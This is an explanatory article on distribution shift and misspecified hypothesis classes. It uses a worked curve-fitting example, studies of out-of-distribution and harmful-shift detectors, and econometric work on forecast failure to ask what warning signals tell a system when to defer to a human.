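# Distribution Shift and Wrong Hypothesis Classes: What an AI System's Warning Signals Detect

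## Why different faults can raise the same warning

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system learned from and the data it receives in use. Misspecification means that none of the models the system could have learned matches the process that generates the data. Both can lead to wrong predictions, so engineers who want a system to hand control to a person when its model is unreliable have to look for both. The two faults share some outward signs.

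*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that took years to build and may no longer suit the spam now in circulation. Junk could keep reaching the user's inbox for different reasons. The spammers may have changed their methods, or the filter may only count words, in which case it could never have told a genuine letter from a forgery that uses the same words in another order.

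### Models, hypothesis classes and deference

A predictive model is a rule that takes an input x and returns a guess at an outcome y. The input might be a patient's age and blood pressure, and the outcome whether the patient develops an infection. The designer first chooses a set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class, and the training procedure then searches it for the rule that best fits past examples. The straight lines a + bx form one such class, and the quadratics a + bx + cx² form a larger one that includes every line, since c can be zero. For a neural network, the class is every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights. A Bayesian learner instead spreads probability over the whole class and shifts it toward the rules that fit the examples, but it can give none to a rule outside the class.

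Deference means handing a decision to a human or other supervisor, or asking one for help. The case for it is strongest where mistakes are permanent. Most learning theory lets a learner try everything, assuming it can make up for early errors later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In their example, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent's experience gives it no way to tell them apart. They propose giving the agent a mentor it can ask for help, such as a doctor who oversees AI surgeons. They prove that, under standard assumptions, an agent can come to perform nearly as well as its mentor while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls toward zero.

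The proof needs a rule for when the agent asks for help. The agent asks when its situation is far from everything it has met before, on the assumption that knowledge carries over less reliably as situations become less similar. This rule suits an agent in unfamiliar surroundings, but the distance between inputs doesn't show whether the right answer to a familiar input has changed.

An agent that asked for help at every step would need no trigger, but it would save nobody any work. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) states that asking for help "defeats autonomy if used whenever confidence drops". A trigger can therefore lead to over-deference, where the system asks even though its own prediction or action would have been sound, or to a missed failure, where it acts without asking even though the model is wrong in a way that matters.

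A model can be good at a task and still judge poorly when to ask for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave leading models of early 2026 a tool for asking a simulated human. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had full information, but only 39.3% when it had to decide for itself what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%, and its questions uncovered only 14% of the missing points. Training with a reward for well-aimed questions improved a smaller model, so the skill can be learned. However, these were gaps in the instructions, which are easier to check for than gaps in what a model has learned.

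*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent pause whenever its next operation lacks something it requires, regardless of the model's confidence. For example, an agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" has to find out which Sarah, how much and why before it calls the payroll tool. The check works because the tool's specification lists what the call requires. An agent that has filled in every field will pass the check even if its model of the situation is wrong.

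To catch that agent, a supervisor needs a signal of the model's reliability, and the usual candidate is some measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 papers on such measures for language models and the agents built on them. It argues that a single score is too coarse to represent unreliability, mainly because the score doesn't show where in a long task the uncertainty arises. A supervisor also can't tell from one score whether the inputs are new, the world has changed, or the model was never adequate.

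### Three ways in which the data can change

Statisticians describe a source of data by its joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and outcome. Anyone may split it into two factors, in either order:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) gives how common each input is, and p(y | x) gives how the outcomes spread once the input is known. The second split starts from how common each outcome is, p(y), and adds the inputs typical of that outcome, p(x | y). Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the joint distribution in use. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the main types as replacements of a single factor, with q for the new one:

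- Covariate shift: p(x) p(y | x) becomes q(x) p(y | x). The inputs change and the relation of outcome to input stays the same.
- Label shift: p(y) p(x | y) becomes q(y) p(x | y). The frequencies of the outcomes change and the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same.
- Concept shift: p(x) p(y | x) becomes p(x) q(y | x). The relation of outcome to input changes.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates covariate shift and concept shift with a hypothetical hospital system that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. If the patients become somewhat younger, the covariate shift is harmless, because the training data contain many young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict. If the hospital starts to admit patients much older than any in the training data, that is also covariate shift, but the predictions may be badly off. A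 new microbe that is especially severe in children causes concept shift, because children of the same age as before now have a different risk.

Diagnosis is a natural example of label shift because the disease causes the symptoms, and an epidemic makes the disease more common without changing how it affects a patient. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones. When one person in ten is sick, someone with the symptom has about a 31% chance of having the disease. When half the population is sick, the chance is 80%. The epidemic directly changes only p(y), but this also changes p(y | x) and p(x), since the symptom now appears in 50% of people, up from 26%. A monitor that tracked inputs and a monitor that tracked the relation of outcome to input would therefore both detect a change.

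The type of shift therefore depends on which factorisation one starts from. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between covariate and label shift subtle. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) distinguish the two by the direction of causation. They use "covariate shift" only when the input determines the outcome, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and "label shift" only when the outcome determines the input, as a disease determines symptoms. They also allow for cases where both factors in a factorisation change at once, which they considered impossible to solve at the time.

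Researchers have never settled on a vocabulary for distribution shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict one another on whether p(y | x) stays fixed. In work on data streams, "real drift" usually means a change in p(y | x) and "virtual drift" a change in p(x), according to Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, instead use "virtual drift" for a shift that leaves a classifier's performance intact. Defining the term this way is risky because whether a change in the inputs does harm depends on the model. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input from a distribution other than the training distribution, and the prediction for it may be right or wrong.

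### A class that never contained the truth

A hypothesis class is well-specified, or realizable, if it contains the process that generates the data, and misspecified if it doesn't. For prediction, the relevant process is usually the conditional distribution p(y | x). In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) write the class as a family of conditional distributions f(y | x; β), one for each setting of the parameters β. This class is well-specified if some setting of β reproduces the true p(y | x) exactly.

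Misspecification is a mismatch between a hypothesis class and the world, so it can be defined without a second dataset. Distribution shift is a difference between two datasets. Hinder and colleagues define its absence without reference to any model, stating as a theorem that a stream of data is free of drift exactly when the data are statistically independent of time. A misspecified class can therefore be used for years without any shift, and the data can shift every week even when the class is well specified.

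A misspecified class leaves structural bias, the error that its best member keeps even with unlimited data. Ge and colleagues, like most theorists, measure excess risk, which hides this bias. Excess risk is a model's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss any member of the class can achieve. A model with zero excess risk is right if the class contains the truth, but otherwise it can still be wrong, because the best member it is compared with has the same structural bias.

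Whether a class fits can also seem to depend on which inputs occur. Suppose the true rule is y = x² and the only inputs so far are 0 and 1. The line y = x matches the curve at both points, so the class of straight lines appears to fit perfectly until an input of 0.5 or 2 arrives. For classification, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) removes this dependence by calling a class realizable only if, for each possible truth, it contains a single hypothesis that makes no errors under any distribution of inputs. By that standard, the class of lines was wrong from the start, and the new input only reveals the misfit.

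In simulation-based inference, researchers train a model on data from a simulator and then apply it to real measurements. This branch of statistics treats misspecification as a kind of shift. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) defines misspecification in the ordinary way, as a true process outside the family that the simulator can produce. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) includes it under "domain shift", meaning any discrepancy between the simulated training data and the observed data. This makes sense because the simulator is both the model and the source of the training data, so an error in the model is a difference between the two datasets. When a hospital trains a model on its own records, however, the training data come from the world, and comparing old records with new ones will not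 reveal that the hypothesis class was too simple for both.

### One curve, two models, four cases

A small example separates the two faults. The outcome y is x² plus random noise, and in training x is drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The score is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the true curve x². It leaves out the noise because no model could predict it and it would add the same constant to every figure below.

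One learner chooses among quadratics, which include the true function, so with plenty of data it finds x² or something very close. The other chooses among straight lines. The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the point of averages, (1/2, 1/3), so its formula is x − 1/6. The gap between the curve and the line is x² − x + 1/6, which is the structural bias of the class of lines on these inputs. The gap is 1/6 at either end of the interval and −1/12 in the middle. It averages to zero, and its square averages to 1/180, or about 0.006. This is small, since the line accounts for fifteen sixteenths of the variation in the curve, and a designer could easily be satisfied with the fit.

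| Case | Model in use | What changes after training | Is the truth in the class? | Squared error beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | quadratic | inputs move to [1, 2] | yes | near 0 |
| B | line | truth becomes x² + 1 | no | 181/180 |
| C | line | nothing | no | 1/180, for ever |
| D | line | inputs move to [1, 2] | no | 241/180 |

In case A, the old and new ranges touch only at x = 1, so every input is new, yet the predictions are still good. The error is near zero rather than exactly zero because a finite training set leaves the coefficients slightly off, and the effect on predictions grows outside the range of the training data. A system that deferred on every unfamiliar input would defer on all of these for no benefit.

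In case B the inputs stay the same and the whole curve rises by 1. The gaps between the line and the old curve average to zero, so the squared error is the old 1/180 plus 1. Almost none of this error comes from the restriction to lines, since a quadratic learner that had found x² exactly would now have an error of 1.

Case C is the line used in the conditions it was trained for. It always guesses too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends. More data of the same kind will not help, because x − 1/6 is already the best possible line. The errors follow the same pattern as before, so nothing stands out against the past. Whether this counts as a missed failure depends on whether an error of 1/180 matters in the application.

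Case D keeps the same line and curve but moves the inputs to [1, 2]. At x = 1 the line is too low by 1/6, and at x = 2 it predicts 11/6 where the truth is 4. The squared gap averages 241/180, about 1.34, which is 241 times the training error. Both faults are needed to produce an error this large. The same move of inputs did almost no harm to the quadratic, and the same line did little harm on the old inputs, so there is no sensible way to divide the error between shift and misspecification. In their preface, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues summarise the general rule that covariate shift is not a problem if the model of outcome given input is true, but that the model can fail if it is not.

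Cases B and D look alike on a chart of error over time. In both, the error stays flat at 1/180 and then jumps above 1, with the line guessing too low by exactly 1 on average. But in B the world has changed, and a better class would not have prevented the failure. In D the curve has not changed, and a quadratic would have prevented it. The error chart alone can't show which of these happened. A chart of the inputs alone isn't enough either, because it can't distinguish D, where the predictions are useless, from A, where they are fine.

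The three scenarios for Prinster and colleagues' sepsis system, with the younger patients, the much older patients and the new microbe, roughly match three of these cases. None matches case C, in which the model was too crude for its patients from the first day. All three scenarios begin with a change, while case C involves no change for a monitor to detect.

Researchers disagree about how much the cause of a failure matters. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should catch wrong predictions, whatever caused them. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) attributes failures of economic forecasts to change and argues that a misspecified model by itself rarely causes them. Ge and colleagues hold that large modern models are so expressive that the truth lies approximately within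 the hypothesis class, so misspecification becomes less of a concern. By contrast, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) argues that even complex models may leave something out, so a robot should explicitly estimate whether any of its hypotheses explains what a person is telling it.

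## The view that only failure matters, whatever its cause

A wrong sepsis prediction harms the patient equally whether the cause is a new microbe, an unusually old patient or a model too crude for its task. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it picks out the model's wrong predictions. This target is also more practical because engineers can define it more precisely than the boundary of the training distribution. Anyone with labelled data can run the model, compare its answers with the true ones and list exactly which predictions a perfect monitor would have rejected.

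### Errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its prediction is correct. If f(x) is the prediction for an input x and Ω(x) is the true answer, the scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect out-of-model-scope monitor accepts every input in the model's scope and rejects all others. The scope is specific to one model, so retraining a network changes which inputs the monitor should reject. A perfect OOD monitor instead accepts every input from the training distribution, so it would accept the same inputs for a good network and a poor one if both were trained on the same data.

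In the example of the curve and the line, an OOD monitor would reject the new inputs in case A, where the quadratic is right, and accept every input in case C, where the line is slightly wrong. Whether an out-of-model-scope monitor should reject anything in case C depends on how much error the user can tolerate. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-based landing, allows for this by defining the scope as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate.

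Guérin and colleagues also object that the boundary of the training distribution is vague. When they progressively brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The images do not clearly become OOD at any of these steps.

Their main experiment shows what even a perfect OOD monitor would miss. They took three image collections as familiar data and paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of the nine sets showed things from categories the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. They tested two network architectures on each pairing, which made 54 scenarios. Because they knew where each image came from, they could simulate a monitor that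 rejected all the unfamiliar images and none of the familiar ones.

This monitor scores 100% at OOD detection. When unfamiliar images belong to unknown categories, every prediction on them is bound to be wrong. Even then, the monitor typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. In the scenarios with altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

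The 7% figure depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network misclassifies 8% of familiar images and every image from an unknown category. If it is given 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD monitor misses 800 of the 10,800 errors, or about 7%. If it is given 10,000 familiar images but only 100 from unknown categories, the monitor misses 800 of 900 errors, or about 89%. A system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs would gain much less from OOD detection than the experiment suggests.

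Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that OOD scores poorly predicted which one caught the most errors. They also found a simple improvement. Engineers usually fit a monitor to all of the network's training images, including the few that the network gets wrong. Leaving those out raised the average share of errors one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, and the monitor rejected almost no additional correct predictions.

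### Different errors, different detectors

Other researchers have adopted the same target. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses it to study where to set a monitor's rejection threshold, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) uses a similar one to compare methods that four research fields had tested separately. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao call their version model-specific OOD detection. Under this definition, a monitor should accept an image if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise, though they still report results separately for each source of error.

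Averly and Chao worked with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and first showed that it makes sense neither to accept nor to reject every image affected by covariate shift. On a set of images in unfamiliar styles, a standard network was right 36% of the time, and a network from CLIP, a model known for coping well with unfamiliar images, was right 61% of the time. Accepting all of these images would let through many errors, and rejecting them all would discard the 61% that CLIP classified correctly. They also tried to reject them all with a common detector, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The detector let through 72% of the restyled images for the standard network and 92% for CLIP. CLIP would therefore score worse on a conventional OOD test, although it was right far more often.

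Averly and Chao then compared five detectors on several networks. The simplest uses the probability that the classifier gives to its top answer, known as the maximum softmax probability. It was the best at catching mistakes on familiar images, and generally the best at separating right from wrong answers on restyled ones. For images from unknown categories, the best detector depended on the network. More accurate networks were usually easier to monitor, but one network trained with a newer recipe was more accurate than many others and its mistakes were harder to catch.

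These results complicate the view that causes don't matter. The detection target can include every error, whatever its cause, but an engineer choosing a detector still has to guess which causes will be common.

### Tests that should stay silent when a shift is harmless

The detectors above evaluate one input at a time. Examining a whole batch of new inputs can help an operator decide whether to withdraw a model altogether. A standard two-sample test compares the batch with the training data and raises an alarm if the two are unlikely to share a distribution. With enough data, the test will detect very small differences, and it doesn't take the model's accuracy into account.

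In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) object that models often cope with inputs outside their training data. They trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. It was almost equally accurate at every angle they tested from −5 to 85 degrees, so an alarm about a batch of digits at 50 degrees would be useless to the operator, even though the digits had shifted.

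Their own test, Detectron, looks for new inputs on which the training data leave the answer open:

1. Train a second classifier from the same hypothesis class as the deployed one. It has to fit the original training data while contradicting the deployed model on as much of the new batch as possible. The weights are such that contradicting the entire batch earns less than getting one more training example right.
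2. Set aside the inputs on which the classifiers now disagree, and train another classifier to contradict the deployed model on the rest. Use up to five such classifiers, and record the share of the batch on which at least one disagrees.
3. Repeat the procedure on many batches of familiar data. Raise an alarm if the new batch produced more disagreement than 95% of them.

If the training data determine the answers for the new batch, a classifier can hardly disagree with the deployed model on that batch without also getting familiar cases wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues tried this test, called Detectron, on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, where the deployed model's accuracy fell from 93% to 81%. With only ten images, Detectron detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best competing method. However, all three shifts in the main experiments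 were harmful, so the results do not show whether Detectron would also flag harmless ones.

Detectron also depends on the hypothesis class. Ginsberg and colleagues give an example in which the true boundary between two categories is curved but the classifiers can only draw straight lines. All the lines that fit the training data then agree about the new batch, even where they are wrong, so the test detects nothing. They call this limitation unavoidable and add that such a crude model would often do badly on familiar data too, so few people would deploy it. Case D suggests that this is too optimistic, because its line fitted well on [0, 1] and failed only when the inputs moved to [1, 2]. Detectron is a test for classifiers, but the same reasoning applies because, with plenty of data, every line that fits well on [0, 1] gives nearly the same bad predictions on [1, 2].

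*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) presents D-SOS, a two-sample test whose null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantially worse than the old one, rather than the usual hypothesis that the two are equal. Medical trials use the same approach to check that a new treatment is no worse than an existing one. D-SOS gives every observation an outlier score and compares how much of each sample lies above a series of thresholds, with more weight on the worst scores. The user defines "worse" by choosing the score, which could measure distance from the training data, the model's uncertainty or its actual errors.

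One illustration uses 150 iris flowers of three species, split at random into training and test sets. A score based only on how well a classifier could tell the two sets apart gave a result about as surprising as eight heads in a row. Scores for prediction error and uncertainty did not indicate that the test set was worse. In a second split, the test set held the most typical flowers. A score for unusual inputs did not indicate a problem, but the scores for error and uncertainty did, because two of the species overlap where the data are densest. This example shows that typical inputs can be hard to classify, though one small dataset can't show how often either mistake happens.

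### Fewer false alarms, but not none

More recent work tries to show, by proof or measurement, that a monitor raises no alarm when a shift is harmless. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, point out that Detectron does not guarantee this and needs access to the training data, which privacy rules may forbid. Their method, D3M, learns a probability distribution over the outputs of a network's last layer. It then draws many alternative sets of predictions and raises an alarm if the largest disagreement with the deployed model is unusually high. They prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms from harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels that are hard for an operator without labels to check.

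Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested 15 existing detection methods and a new one, CALD, on 14 datasets. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered the model's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. On a dataset about adult incomes, the shift raised accuracy by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 existing methods raised an alarm on nearly every batch. Several methods scored very well on harmful shifts because they raised an alarm almost regardless of whether the shift was harmful.

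CALD briefly retrains the last part of a model to get some familiar labelled cases right while contradicting the model's original predictions on the new batch. These aims conflict if the batch is familiar, so CALD flags a batch when the error on the labelled cases is unusually low. With the better of two models, it flagged at least 99% of the batches in six of the seven harmful shifts. It flagged at most 24% of the batches in five of the seven harmless shifts, but more than 90% in the other two. The researchers tuned CALD for each dataset using known shifted data, which an operator wouldn't have, although a fixed setting did about as well on average.

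The remaining false alarms occur because a monitor without labels can't identify the inputs that the model gets wrong. A shift lowers accuracy only if it makes those inputs more common, but the monitor also responds to changes among inputs that the model gets right. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues conclude that no such monitor can raise an alarm exactly when a shift lowers accuracy.

Concept shift is also outside CALD's scope. In case B the inputs and predictions are the same as before the curve rose, so a monitor that uses only those can't detect the change. Monitors without labels are meant to catch failures from any cause, but they can only catch failures that leave some trace in the inputs. Catching the rest requires observed outcomes, which *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses to track a deployed model's loss over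 time.

### Stopping without a diagnosis

A monitor meant to predict errors has to learn from errors or from a proxy for them. Guérin and colleagues study the case where the engineer has no examples of unsafe inputs. They acknowledge that out-of-model-scope and OOD monitors are then built the same way and differ in how researchers evaluate them. A better evaluation target helps an engineer choose among monitors, but it doesn't supply the missing information about future errors. An engineer can instead train a second model to estimate the first one's errors, as Amoukou and colleagues did in 2024, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Such an estimator learns from past errors and may not recognise a new kind.

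Another objection is that if a monitor detects failures but not their causes, the operator knows when to stop but not what to repair. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that the same shift in a model's inputs can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. If the software is at fault, engineers should fix it and may not need to change the model.

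A defender of the view can reply that deciding whether to stop is urgent and that diagnosis can follow. Guérin and colleagues describe a monitor's task as catching errors before they spread through the rest of the system. If a camera system misjudges the position of a runway, the aircraft has to abandon the landing at once, and engineers can find out why the system failed once the aircraft is safely on the ground. A wrong repair can also do harm, which is another reason not to rush the diagnosis.

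The reply is convincing where a stop is brief and safe. It is weaker for a lasting fault such as the one in case C, because a monitor that correctly rejects the same inputs every day will keep sending them to a human until somebody finds the cause. The cause can also affect whether to stop at all. In experiments with simulated faults, Leest and colleagues found that separating population changes from data faults generally improved their estimates of both the model's current performance and how much a repair would help.

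## The view that change, not a wrong model, makes predictions fail

In case C the line keeps making the same small errors forever, and many economic forecasters would not call that a failure. In econometrics, the statistical study of economic data, Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that a wrong model seldom makes forecasts go badly wrong unless the economy also changes. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (2010), they call unexpected shifts in long-run averages "the key culprit". The 2016 review by Castle and colleagues gives the argument in short algebraic form.

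### Failure relative to the record

Castle and colleagues define forecast failure as accuracy significantly worse than the forecaster expected. That expectation usually comes from how well the model fitted past data. A model that has always missed by about two percentage points has not failed if it keeps missing by two. By this definition, cases B and D fail but case C never does. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, use a similar definition and trace breakdowns mainly to instability in the process that generates the data.

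Traditional forecasting theory assumed that the model was good and that the economy would stay much the same, in which case forecasts should not have failed. Clements and Hendry assumed instead that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies sometimes shift abruptly. To find out which of these makes forecasts fail, they considered a wrong model in an unchanging world and then a correct model in a changing one.

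### A wrong model in a stable world

A process is stationary if its statistical properties, such as averages and variances, stay the same over time. Suppose a stationary outcome y depends on two unrelated inputs, z₁ and z₂, whose long-run means are κ₁ and κ₂. Castle and colleagues allow any number of inputs, but two are enough to show the idea:

y = θ + β₁(z₁ − κ₁) + β₂(z₂ − κ₂) + ε

Here θ is the long-run mean of y, and ε is noise that averages zero. A forecaster who doesn't know about z₂ fits a model with only a constant and z₁. Every forecast then leaves out β₂(z₂ − κ₂), which also averages zero, so the forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average.

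Omitting z₂ does make the errors larger. If the noise has variance 1, β₂ is 1 and z₂ has variance 3, the average squared error is 4, compared with 1 for a model with both inputs. But the error was also 4 in the data used to fit the model. A test for forecast failure compares these two errors, which are equal, so it detects no failure. Leaving out an input can even improve forecasts if its effect is close to zero, because estimating the effect from limited data adds error.

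Castle and colleagues allow two exceptions. The argument requires the omitted terms to average zero, so it doesn't apply when a forecaster gets a fixed term wrong, for example by leaving out the constant when θ is not zero. It also doesn't apply when the forecaster miscalculates the margin of error. If errors of the same sign tend to follow one another, the usual formulas can make the margin too narrow, and a test may then signal a change that never happened.

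### A correct model after a shift

Now suppose the forecaster has found the exact process, with both inputs, and θ falls from 2 to −3. Castle and colleagues call such a change in the long-run mean a location shift. The forecasts are then too high by 5 on average until the forecaster revises the estimate of θ. The average squared error rises from 1 to 1 + 25 = 26. For the model without z₂, it rises from 4 to 29. The correct model therefore fails more relative to its own record, since its error grows 26-fold and the wrong model's grows about sevenfold.

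Other changes do less harm to forecasts. If β₁ and β₂ change but all the long-run means stay the same, the errors become more variable but still average zero.

Many economic models pull each forecast back towards an equilibrium, such as a normal rate of unemployment. After a location shift, these models keep pulling forecasts towards the old equilibrium, even when every recent outcome has been close to the new one.

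### Why failure still requires a wrong model

Castle and colleagues also make a converse claim, that misspecification is necessary for forecast failure, because a model that matched the process at all times would never fail. The example of the correct model is consistent with this claim. That model was correct only until θ changed, so it was misspecified over the whole period that includes the shift.

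Clements and Hendry make the same point with a model that contains a switch. If the forecaster adds a term that equals 0 before the shift and −5 afterwards, the extended model has constant coefficients and no break. Whether a break occurs therefore depends on the model as well as on the process. They assume that in practice forecasters don't know what determines the switch, so they can't include it in advance.

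The two claims are compatible because they concern different periods. A constant mismatch doesn't worsen a model's record, so failure requires the mismatch to grow. It can grow because θ changes or because an omitted input changes. Suppose the average of z₂ rises by 5 and its effect on y stays the same, so that y also rises by 5. A forecaster who includes z₂ sees the rise and adjusts, while one who omits it is too low by 5 every time. In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, Hendry (2000) accepts that omitting an important variable can combine with a shift elsewhere in the economy to cause failure. Case D has the same structure, with x² as the omitted input. Blaming change instead of the model is misleading in such cases.

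### Forecasts that recover

A forecaster who can't predict shifts can still recover from them quickly. Intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If θ has fallen by 5, the latest error is about −5, so the next forecast drops by about the right amount. Differencing instead predicts the next change in a series from recent changes, which removes θ and any outdated equilibrium from the calculation. Castle and colleagues show that differencing an already estimated model is equivalent to adding its latest error.

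The correction also increases variance, because the latest error contains noise that will not recur, and the correction carries this noise into the next forecast. For the correct model in the example, the correction reduces the average squared error after the shift from 26 to 2, but if θ had never moved, it would have doubled the error from 1 to 2. Castle and colleagues compare these devices to insurance, which is worthwhile when shifts are large relative to the noise.

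These devices need no diagnosis, because the latest outcome already reflects every omitted influence and every recent change. They can't correct the first forecast after a shift, since no error has yet revealed it. They also need outcomes to arrive promptly, which seriously limits their use in a system whose predictions take months or years to check.

### Britain after 2008

Castle and colleagues tested the argument on the recession that began in 2008. For economic growth, they fitted models to data from 1958 to 2007 and made one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 2008 to 2011. For unemployment, they used annual data from 1865 to 2008 and made one-year-ahead forecasts for 2009 to 2014. The table gives results for one standard model of each series and its differenced version. The average error is the mean of the outcome minus the forecast, and the typical error is the square root of the average squared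 error. All figures are in percentage points.

| Series | Method | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | standard model | −1.21 | 2.04 |
| Annual GDP growth | differenced | −0.02 | 1.14 |
| Unemployment rate | standard model | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | differenced | −0.24 | 1.10 |

The standard model of growth was far too optimistic on average, and differencing removed nearly all of that bias. Another robust device, predicting that growth would repeat its latest value, did less well. Its average error was only −0.11, but its typical error was 1.61, almost as large as the 1.65 of a simple model based on past growth.

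For unemployment, differencing made the forecasts worse. Output had fallen by 6%, yet unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. In the early 1990s, a 2% fall in output had raised unemployment from 7% to 10%. Castle and colleagues suggest that the fall in growth and a fall in real interest rates largely offset each other's effects on unemployment, so its average did not shift. In two earlier periods when the average did shift, 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, robust devices forecast better.

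The results fit the theory, but six annual forecasts are little evidence, and the explanation came after the outcome. In 2009 a forecaster could not have known whether the protection would outweigh its drawbacks. Another comparison in the review shows that the choice of model also mattered. A model that predicted unemployment from growth alone did far worse after 2008 than one that also used interest rates and inflation. Both models were tested on the same recession, so the difference came from the variables each left out.

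### Right on average, wrong for a decision

Forecasts that are right on average can still be dangerous for the person who relies on one of them. Suppose one patient in ten has an immune disorder that raises the risk of sepsis to 30%, while the risk for everyone else is 5%. A model that leaves out the disorder might give every patient the average risk, 7.5%. If nothing changes, the model never suffers a forecast failure, yet it understates the risk for patients with the disorder by a factor of four. A system that deferred to a doctor only when its record worsened would never defer for these patients. Hendry himself stated a limit of this kind with Mizon in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy* (1999), where they write that in a stationary world a wrong model forecasts within its expected margins on average, "excluding rare events".

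Averages over time can hide errors in the same way. Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, examined inflation forecasts by the US Federal Reserve and by a panel of professional forecasters. Both were too low in the 1970s and too high for a long time after 1980. These errors nearly cancelled out, so a traditional test found no sign of bias, with p-values of about 0.8. A test applied to successive shorter periods rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

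A good forecasting record also doesn't establish what an action would cause, which a decision may depend on. Hendry simulated an economy with two variables and reversed the sign of almost every coefficient halfway through 120 periods, while keeping the long-run averages at zero. In 1,000 runs, a standard test detected this change less than 25% of the time. Yet most responses to a sudden disturbance had changed sign, so a model fitted to the whole period would have misled a policymaker who relied on it.

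Hendry also concludes that forecast failure need not discredit a model as a guide to policy. In Hendry and Mizon's example, a model of taxes and benefits may correctly predict how a new tax rate would change revenue even when an unrelated shift in consumer spending makes its forecast of total revenue wrong. A purely statistical method might forecast the total better, but if it does not include the tax rate, it predicts that changing the rate will have no effect.

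### How much stationarity assumes

The proof that wrong models are harmless assumes a stationary world, and Castle and colleagues do not think economies are stationary. They find repeated shifts in British growth since the 1950s, many of which coincide with major unexpected policy changes. In a changing world, the variables a model omits may change too.

Changes other than location shifts can also make forecasts fail. Rossi shows that forecasts can get worse even when every coefficient stays constant, because an omitted input becomes more variable. In the two-input example, if the variance of z₂ rises from 3 to 15, the average squared error of the model without z₂ rises from 4 to 16, although its forecasts are still right on average. The error of the model with both inputs stays at 1. Rossi also shows that coefficients can change without affecting accuracy if other changes offset them. She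 concludes that anyone interested in forecasting performance should measure it directly instead of testing for breaks in coefficients.

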